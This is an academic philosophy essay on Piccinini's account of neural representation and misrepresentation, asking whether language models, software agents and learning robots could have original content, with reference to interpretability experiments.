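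The frog example fails Piccinini's test. He concedes in a footnote that frogs eat many things besides flies, so "fly" and "food" do not pick out the same things. He leaves it to neuroscientists to find the correct description. But on Egan's reading of their practice, the correct description depends on what they want to explain. A scientist studying the frog's place in its habitat might choose "fly", and one studying its visual system might choose "small dark moving thing". If both choices are equally good, further research will not settle which is correct.

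The choice also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet rolled past it. The frog has represented the pellet correctly if the signal means "small dark moving thing", but incorrectly if it means "food". Piccinini can accept some vagueness, as Heemskerk does for any scientific concept, but not so much that we can't tell whether the animal has made a mistake.

### Why the flower and not the retina

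Piccinini points out that when an animal moves while looking at a flower, the activity in its retina changes but the flower stays where it is. A small eye movement shifts the image on the retina, and a few steps forward enlarge it. To predict the next image, the brain can keep a stable estimate of the flower's size and position and use it to work out the effect of each movement. The animal can use the same estimate to reach for the flower. A state that tracked only the current retinal pattern would be out of date after every glance. So a system that learns by predicting the results of its movements has to find what stays constant about the object and discard regularities that belong only to the retina.

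Piccinini's account of function fits better with the view that neural states represent distant objects, such as flowers and predators, because animals survive by dealing with those objects rather than with their own retinas. A sceptic could say that the brain has merely learned which retinal patterns follow which, given its movements, and this description would fit the same predictions. Egan thinks theorists prefer the distant object because naming it makes the animal's success easier to explain. Piccinini can point to something in the animal itself, which makes his answer on distality one of the more convincing of the six.

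### When a horse looks like a cow

His account of misrepresentation also uses predictions. When an animal mistakes a horse for a cow in the dark, its cow representation leads it to expect that the thing will look more like a cow up close, may moo, and will leave a cow's footprints. As the animal approaches, the shape fits its horse representation better, and if its nervous system is working properly, it switches to that representation.

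Piccinini therefore defines a misrepresentation as a representation that makes worse predictions about a stimulus than another representation available to the system. Let E(r) be the total error in the predictions that representation r would make about the stimulus under various possible conditions. Then r misrepresents if the system has another representation r′ such that E(r′) < E(r). Because the conditions only have to be possible, the animal is wrong even if the horse leaves before the animal can discover the error.

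The definition gives a strange result for an animal that has never learned about horses. If its cow representation predicts a horse's behaviour better than any other representation it has, the animal is not misrepresenting the horse when it takes it for a cow. Once the animal has learned about horses, the same response to the same horse becomes a mistake. Piccinini could say that the earlier response was still inaccurate, since he thinks accuracy comes in degrees. But then the error consists in the poor fit between the representation and the horse, and the comparison with an alternative would explain only how the animal can discover the error.

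Piccinini cites a similar theory that handles this case better. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) starts from a dilemma for Dretske's view that a period of learning fixes what a state N indicates. If N indicates F only when P(F | N) = 1 during that period, the content is definite, but the animal can never make a mistake while learning. If a lower probability is enough, mistakes are possible, but N then indicates many things at once. Buckner proposes that a representation's content is whatever the animal would reliably come to track better over time by learning from its prediction errors. If the animal would eventually learn to exclude horses, then taking a horse for a cow is already a mistake. The drawback is that the content now depends on what the animal would learn in a likely future, and more than one future may be likely.

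Error correction alone does not prove that a system represents anything. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a machine that tries one key after another in a lock, moving on whenever it meets resistance. It responds to a mismatch and eventually succeeds, but nothing in it represents the lock. Piccinini has a good reply, since this machine has no simulation and makes no predictions about the lock. But the reply depends on his whole account of representation, so the ability to correct errors is not independent evidence that neural states have content.

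### From tracking to thought

All six answers concern states that track real things. People can also think about centaurs, which don't exist, so no neuron could get its content by tracking them. Morgan and Piccinini suggest that a representation of a centaur could get its content from its parts, which would represent a man's head and torso, a horse's body, and how the two fit together. They call this sketch "simplistic".

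Piccinini develops the idea in his 2020 chapter *Nonnatural Mental Representation*. Natural representation is the kind of tracking described so far. For nonnatural representation, the system must also be able to simulate an environment other than the actual one offline, meaning independently of what its senses currently register. It must also have an internal signal or state that keeps track of how the simulation departs from the actual environment. This signal or state distinguishes imagination from error. Someone who imagines a horse in an empty field represents something false but is not mistaken, because their brain registers that the horse is not there.

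Thinking that all horses are mammals differs from imagining a horse. The thought has parts that combine like the words of a sentence, and it is strictly true or false. Jerry Fodor explained such thoughts by proposing a language of thought, a system of sentence-like representations that the brain processes much as a digital computer processes symbols. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) keeps the comparison with language but rejects the comparison with digital computers.

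Piccinini says that language-like representations need parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into simple sentences, which can then combine into complex ones. Fodor's version of the language of thought also requires digits, which are states of a limited number of types that a system can reliably tell apart and string together in a definite order. Piccinini argues that evidence about how neurons work rules out digits in the brain. Language doesn't need digits either, since people can write in cursive or in pictographs. Brains can sort things into sharp categories even though neural activity is graded, and he thinks this is enough to process language-like thoughts. He calls his alternative a nonclassical language of thought and leaves open how much of it is innate.

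Piccinini has worked out this step much less fully than the account of tracking. The chapter states what a system must be able to do to represent nonactual situations, and the report states what kind of code and computation the brain could use for sentence-like thought. Neither explains how graded accuracy about a target becomes strict truth or falsehood. Piccinini wrote in 2022 that the full story still had to be told. He says a detailed model of the nonclassical version is beyond the scope of the 2025 report, which he planned to draw on for a book.

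## What artificial networks have and lack on this account

Artificial neural networks consist of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, and they also learn, through training that changes the strengths of the connections. Piccinini compares the main ways of training them with active learning, in which an animal learns from the effects of its own actions. In this comparison he also gives his fullest indication of what a machine would need in order to have original content.

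### How brains and machines learn

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, for example by labeling thousands of photographs, and a program adjusts the network's connections whenever the network's output differs from the label. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the connections adjust to similarities and associations in the data. Self-supervised learning is a newer variety in which the corrections come from the data. The network predicts one part of an input from another, such as the next word of a sentence from the words before it, and prediction errors change the connections. In reinforcement learning, the network produces actions, and a reward signal makes the successful ones more likely.

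Nobody labels what a kitten sees or calculates how its brain should change, so its learning is not supervised. It isn't unsupervised in the traditional sense either, because the kitten gets feedback from outside. Piccinini considers self-supervised learning closer to how brains learn, because brains also predict their input and learn from the errors. But a network that predicts missing words usually has no body, and its predictions don't affect what it receives next.

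Reinforcement learning adds action, but Piccinini still sees four differences between animals and networks. First, animals learn in the real world and fairly quickly. The methods he describes in 2022 were so inefficient that robots learned realistic tasks in simulation and then transferred what they had learned to the real world, with some success. He cites OpenAI's work on a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. Second, animals have internal signals that evaluate how things are going, while an ordinary network depends on a reward from outside. Third, animals have several kinds of these signals, such as hunger and pain, while a network typically has one kind of reward. Fourth, a child has to learn what "Yes" and "No" mean before it can learn from a parent who says them, but a network's reward needs no interpretation because it enters the training procedure directly as a number.

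The difference in speed could disappear as methods improve, and it has no obvious connection with content. Engineers could also give a robot several internal signals, such as one for a low battery and one for a strained joint. It is less clear whether such signals would evaluate anything for the robot itself.

### What learning gives a network

An ordinary computer's processor applies stored instructions to stored data while its circuits stay the same. Piccinini allows that the instructions have a kind of internal meaning, because each corresponds to an operation of the processor. The data can mean anything or nothing, since the same digits could stand for a price or a temperature. Any content they have is derivative, because it comes from programmers and users.

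Piccinini holds that his solution to the coordination problem works for artificial networks that learn as well as for brains, since in both a single learning process builds the representations and the operations on them. This is a large concession, because he considers coordination one of the harder problems.

Piccinini does not think coordination is enough for original content or for content that causes behaviour. For original content, he says, the network must also be embodied, embedded and enactive. It needs a body that moves in response to its signals and sends signals back, surroundings it can act on, and a continuous exchange with both. He does not list affect here, though he says elsewhere in the article that active learning requires it. So it is unclear whether a robot with no evaluative signals of its own could have original content.

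In his 2025 report on the language of thought, Piccinini uses artificial networks for a different purpose, as evidence that processing language does not require digital symbols. His examples are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can produce text themselves. He points out that they encode information as continuous values, process it by nondigital operations such as matrix multiplication, and learn by association instead of by testing explicit hypotheses. Yet they handle language far better than systems built on symbols. To the extent that their internal states mirror the structure of language, he counts them as direct confirmation that language-like representation and computation go together.

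He also says in passing that artificial networks can represent abstract contents. This does not mean that he thinks their content is original, because the 2025 report also counts strings of digits in a computer as representations. Neither that report nor the 2022 article says whether any language model has original content.

### Does a text-only model track the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system with access only to text cannot grasp what the text is about. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. But it has never encountered a coconut, and nothing seems to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

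Structural representation may offer a way around this argument, because a system could have an internal model that matches the world even if it learned the model from text. Researchers have found many such matches. The activity of a layer of n units at one moment is a vector, a list of n numbers that can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tend to produce nearby points in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the space that correspond to the order of historical events and the positions of places.

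Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that these matches alone do not show that a model represents colours or places. Some could be coincidences, and others could be side effects of how people write. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a model that captures only patterns of word use will also match the colours to some degree. Williams therefore sets two tests. The relations among the internal states must affect the model's processing, and how closely they match the world must help explain the model's success.

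An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) bears on the first test. They gave language models an example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its current state. With this addition the model produced "Warsaw", and without it the model would have produced "Poland". In simplified form,

state for "Poland" + v → "Warsaw".

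The experimenters then added the same vector v while the model was processing other prompts. A state that would have led to "China" now led to "Beijing", and one that would have led to "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu". The relation between a country and its capital seems to correspond to a roughly constant step in the model's space, and the output depends on that step. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city higher in the model's ranking of possible outputs. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

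Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, identifies attention heads as a part of current models that can use relations between vectors. Attention heads control how much each part of a text affects the processing of the others. They calculate dot products between vectors, so the distance between two states can affect what the model does next. Recurrent networks, an older kind, compress a text into one hidden vector and have no operation that compares vectors in this way.

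Newer interventions change how the elements of a sentence fit together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated a network's vector for a sentence by the formula

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Each f is a vector for a word, each r is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ is an operation that binds the two. W and b adjust the result to the network's own space. When the researchers replaced the network's vectors with ones calculated from the formula, its behaviour hardly changed. They also took the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the subject to the object inside the network. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

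This is strong evidence that the processing depends on relations among internal states. It also supports Piccinini's suggestion that language models mirror the structure of language, although the vectors are continuous and the experiment found no digits. But subject and object are roles in a sentence, so the experiment does not show whether the network represents doctors and lawyers or only the words for them.

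### What counts as success?

The second test is harder to apply because it depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but still succeeds at predicting what people write. A match with actual geography can explain success at naming the capital more directly than success at predicting what people write.

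Williams identifies the task from the model's training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training favours likely continuations even when they are false. Many developers then use human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward in further training. If people prefer accurate answers, accuracy helps to shape the model, and Williams concludes that the model's task can include getting the facts right. This argument is limited because human feedback rewards what people take to be accurate. In the Kraków case, reviewers who had not heard about the move would still prefer "Warsaw".

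Even a model that has learned only to predict text might use an accurate internal map to do so. To test this, Williams proposes altering the model's internal space to match either the real world or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The statistics of text can differ from the facts, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital.

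Chen and colleagues have done part of this. When they shifted two models' internal states for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming each city's country. Shifts toward the true coordinates helped only slightly. The result suggests that the models use something like a map. However, they did not test the rival explanation by similarly altering how well the internal states matched text statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been trained with human feedback.

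On Piccinini's account, a function is a stable contribution to present goals, so a model's training history does not determine its task. People who ask a chatbot for the capital of Poland usually need the right city, however its developers trained it. This makes it easier to say that the model has the function of being accurate, but that function then depends on its users.

### Rival verdicts

Contrary to Piccinini, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models can have meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. In their view, training on human preferences can give internal states the function of tracking the world, and prediction alone may do so in limited domains. They hold that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning, but they do not claim that these models understand anything. They disagree with Piccinini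 about whether training alone can give a state a function, or whether the system must also learn through its own actions and contribute to some organism's goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Piccinini's theory combines elements of several of these, so if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, his requirement of situated learning is what would exclude text-only models.

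Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Their argument is about the text a model produces. Piccinini thinks a frog's brain states have content even though the frog does not intend to say anything, so the argument could be sound and still leave open whether a model's internal states represent anything.

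Text can also get its meaning from people. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, by Krzanowski (2025), attributes the apparent meaning of models' outputs to the people who interpret them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead attributes the outputs' meaning to the intentions behind a model's design, and defends the view that the outputs can be true or false. Piccinini could accept either account of the outputs, since he allows that words and computer data have derivative content.

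### Three cases

Piccinini has not judged the three systems described here. The verdicts come from applying his criteria to them.

A text-only language model probably has internal structures that match parts of the world and affect what it does. It can also produce text about Warsaw when nothing there is sending it signals. But signals from Warsaw reach it only through what people have written, and it can respond only with more text. It has no body, and during its initial training its predictions do not change the text that comes next. In conversation, its answers affect what the user writes, but it normally does not learn while people are using it. On Piccinini's criteria, it lacks original content about Warsaw.

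His answer to the distality problem, which relies on an animal's movements, supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. Text is to the model what the image on the retina is to an animal, and the model cannot move around a city to see what stays the same. But thousands of people describe the same city from different points of view. A model that tracked the city itself might predict all their descriptions better, so text alone may provide some of the variation that movement gives an animal.

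The second case is a software agent, a language model that operates a computer and learns from rewards for completing tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers increasingly build language models into systems that use tools. When such an agent deletes a file, the file is gone the next time the agent looks for it. An internal state could track the file, guide what the agent does with it and help it plan while the file is not on display. The agent therefore comes much closer to meeting the criteria for representing files than for representing cities.

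An agent rewarded for finishing a task may still not have learned to predict the results of each action. If it acts in turns and learns only in separate training sessions, it also lacks the constant real-time feedback that Piccinini describes. The criteria were written for animals, so it is hard to decide whether a keyboard and screen, or their software equivalents, could count as a body.

The third case is a robot that learns to pick up cups by trying. It sends commands to its arm, uses copies of them to predict what its camera and touch sensors will register, and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. If it keeps doing this as it works, it has the four features of a structural representation and is embodied, embedded and enactive. A body alone would not be enough. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break a request, such as help with a spilled drink,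 into steps like finding a sponge. The robot acts in the world, but its language model did not necessarily learn about sponges by handling them.

A more general objection concerns how any such system begins to represent. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that leading theories of content explain it with concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Piccinini treats representing as a role within a mechanism, and Wu asks how a mechanism first comes to have that role. Piccinini gives part of an answer in the 2022 article, where he says that a developing nervous system starts with some ability to process inputs, produce outputs and learn from feedback, and that its first operations may be partly random. The robot could start in the same way, without any content. But Piccinini does not say at what point in learning its states would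 begin to represent cups.

### Whose goals does a machine serve?

The robot's states also need functions. Piccinini says artefacts have functions if they contribute stably to the goals of the organisms that build or use them. A state in the robot could therefore have the function of tracking cups because this helps the robot's owner. This raises the question of whether the state's content is original or borrowed from the owner.

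One reason to call the robot's content original is that the owner gives the robot a purpose but does not interpret its internal states. The owner may not know that these states exist, let alone what they track. The robot learned to connect them with cups through its own movements. A goal such as survival also requires no mind, so it does not start the regress of interpreters that original content has to stop.

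Suppose a farmer's robot has learned to pick out ripe tomatoes, and a toymaker buys it to pick out red balls. If functions depend on present contributions to users' goals, the state that responded to tomatoes may now have the function of tracking balls, although nothing inside the robot has changed. Similarly, the meaning of the word "burro" depends on who is using it. The content of a frog's visual signals might also change if the frog moved to a new habitat, but that change would depend on the frog's own needs.

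The difficulty would disappear if the machine had goals of its own. On Piccinini's account, its reward signals must serve those goals, but the machine need not have set them up itself, since evolution set up the frog's. He attributes the basic biological goals to organisms, which he characterises by how they are organised. Their parts help to maintain one another, and they do work to preserve the conditions that make the work possible. They must also achieve the four biological goals at least sometimes. This description does not require flesh, so a machine could in principle satisfy it, but a robot that recharges itself and otherwise depends on people for repairs and spare parts does not.

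Piccinini ends the 2022 article by saying that his proposal hints at what artefacts should be like to acquire the basic cognitive abilities of brains. This suggests he does not think machines must become organisms first. If so, he needs to explain how a robot's states can have original content when their functions depend on someone else's goals.
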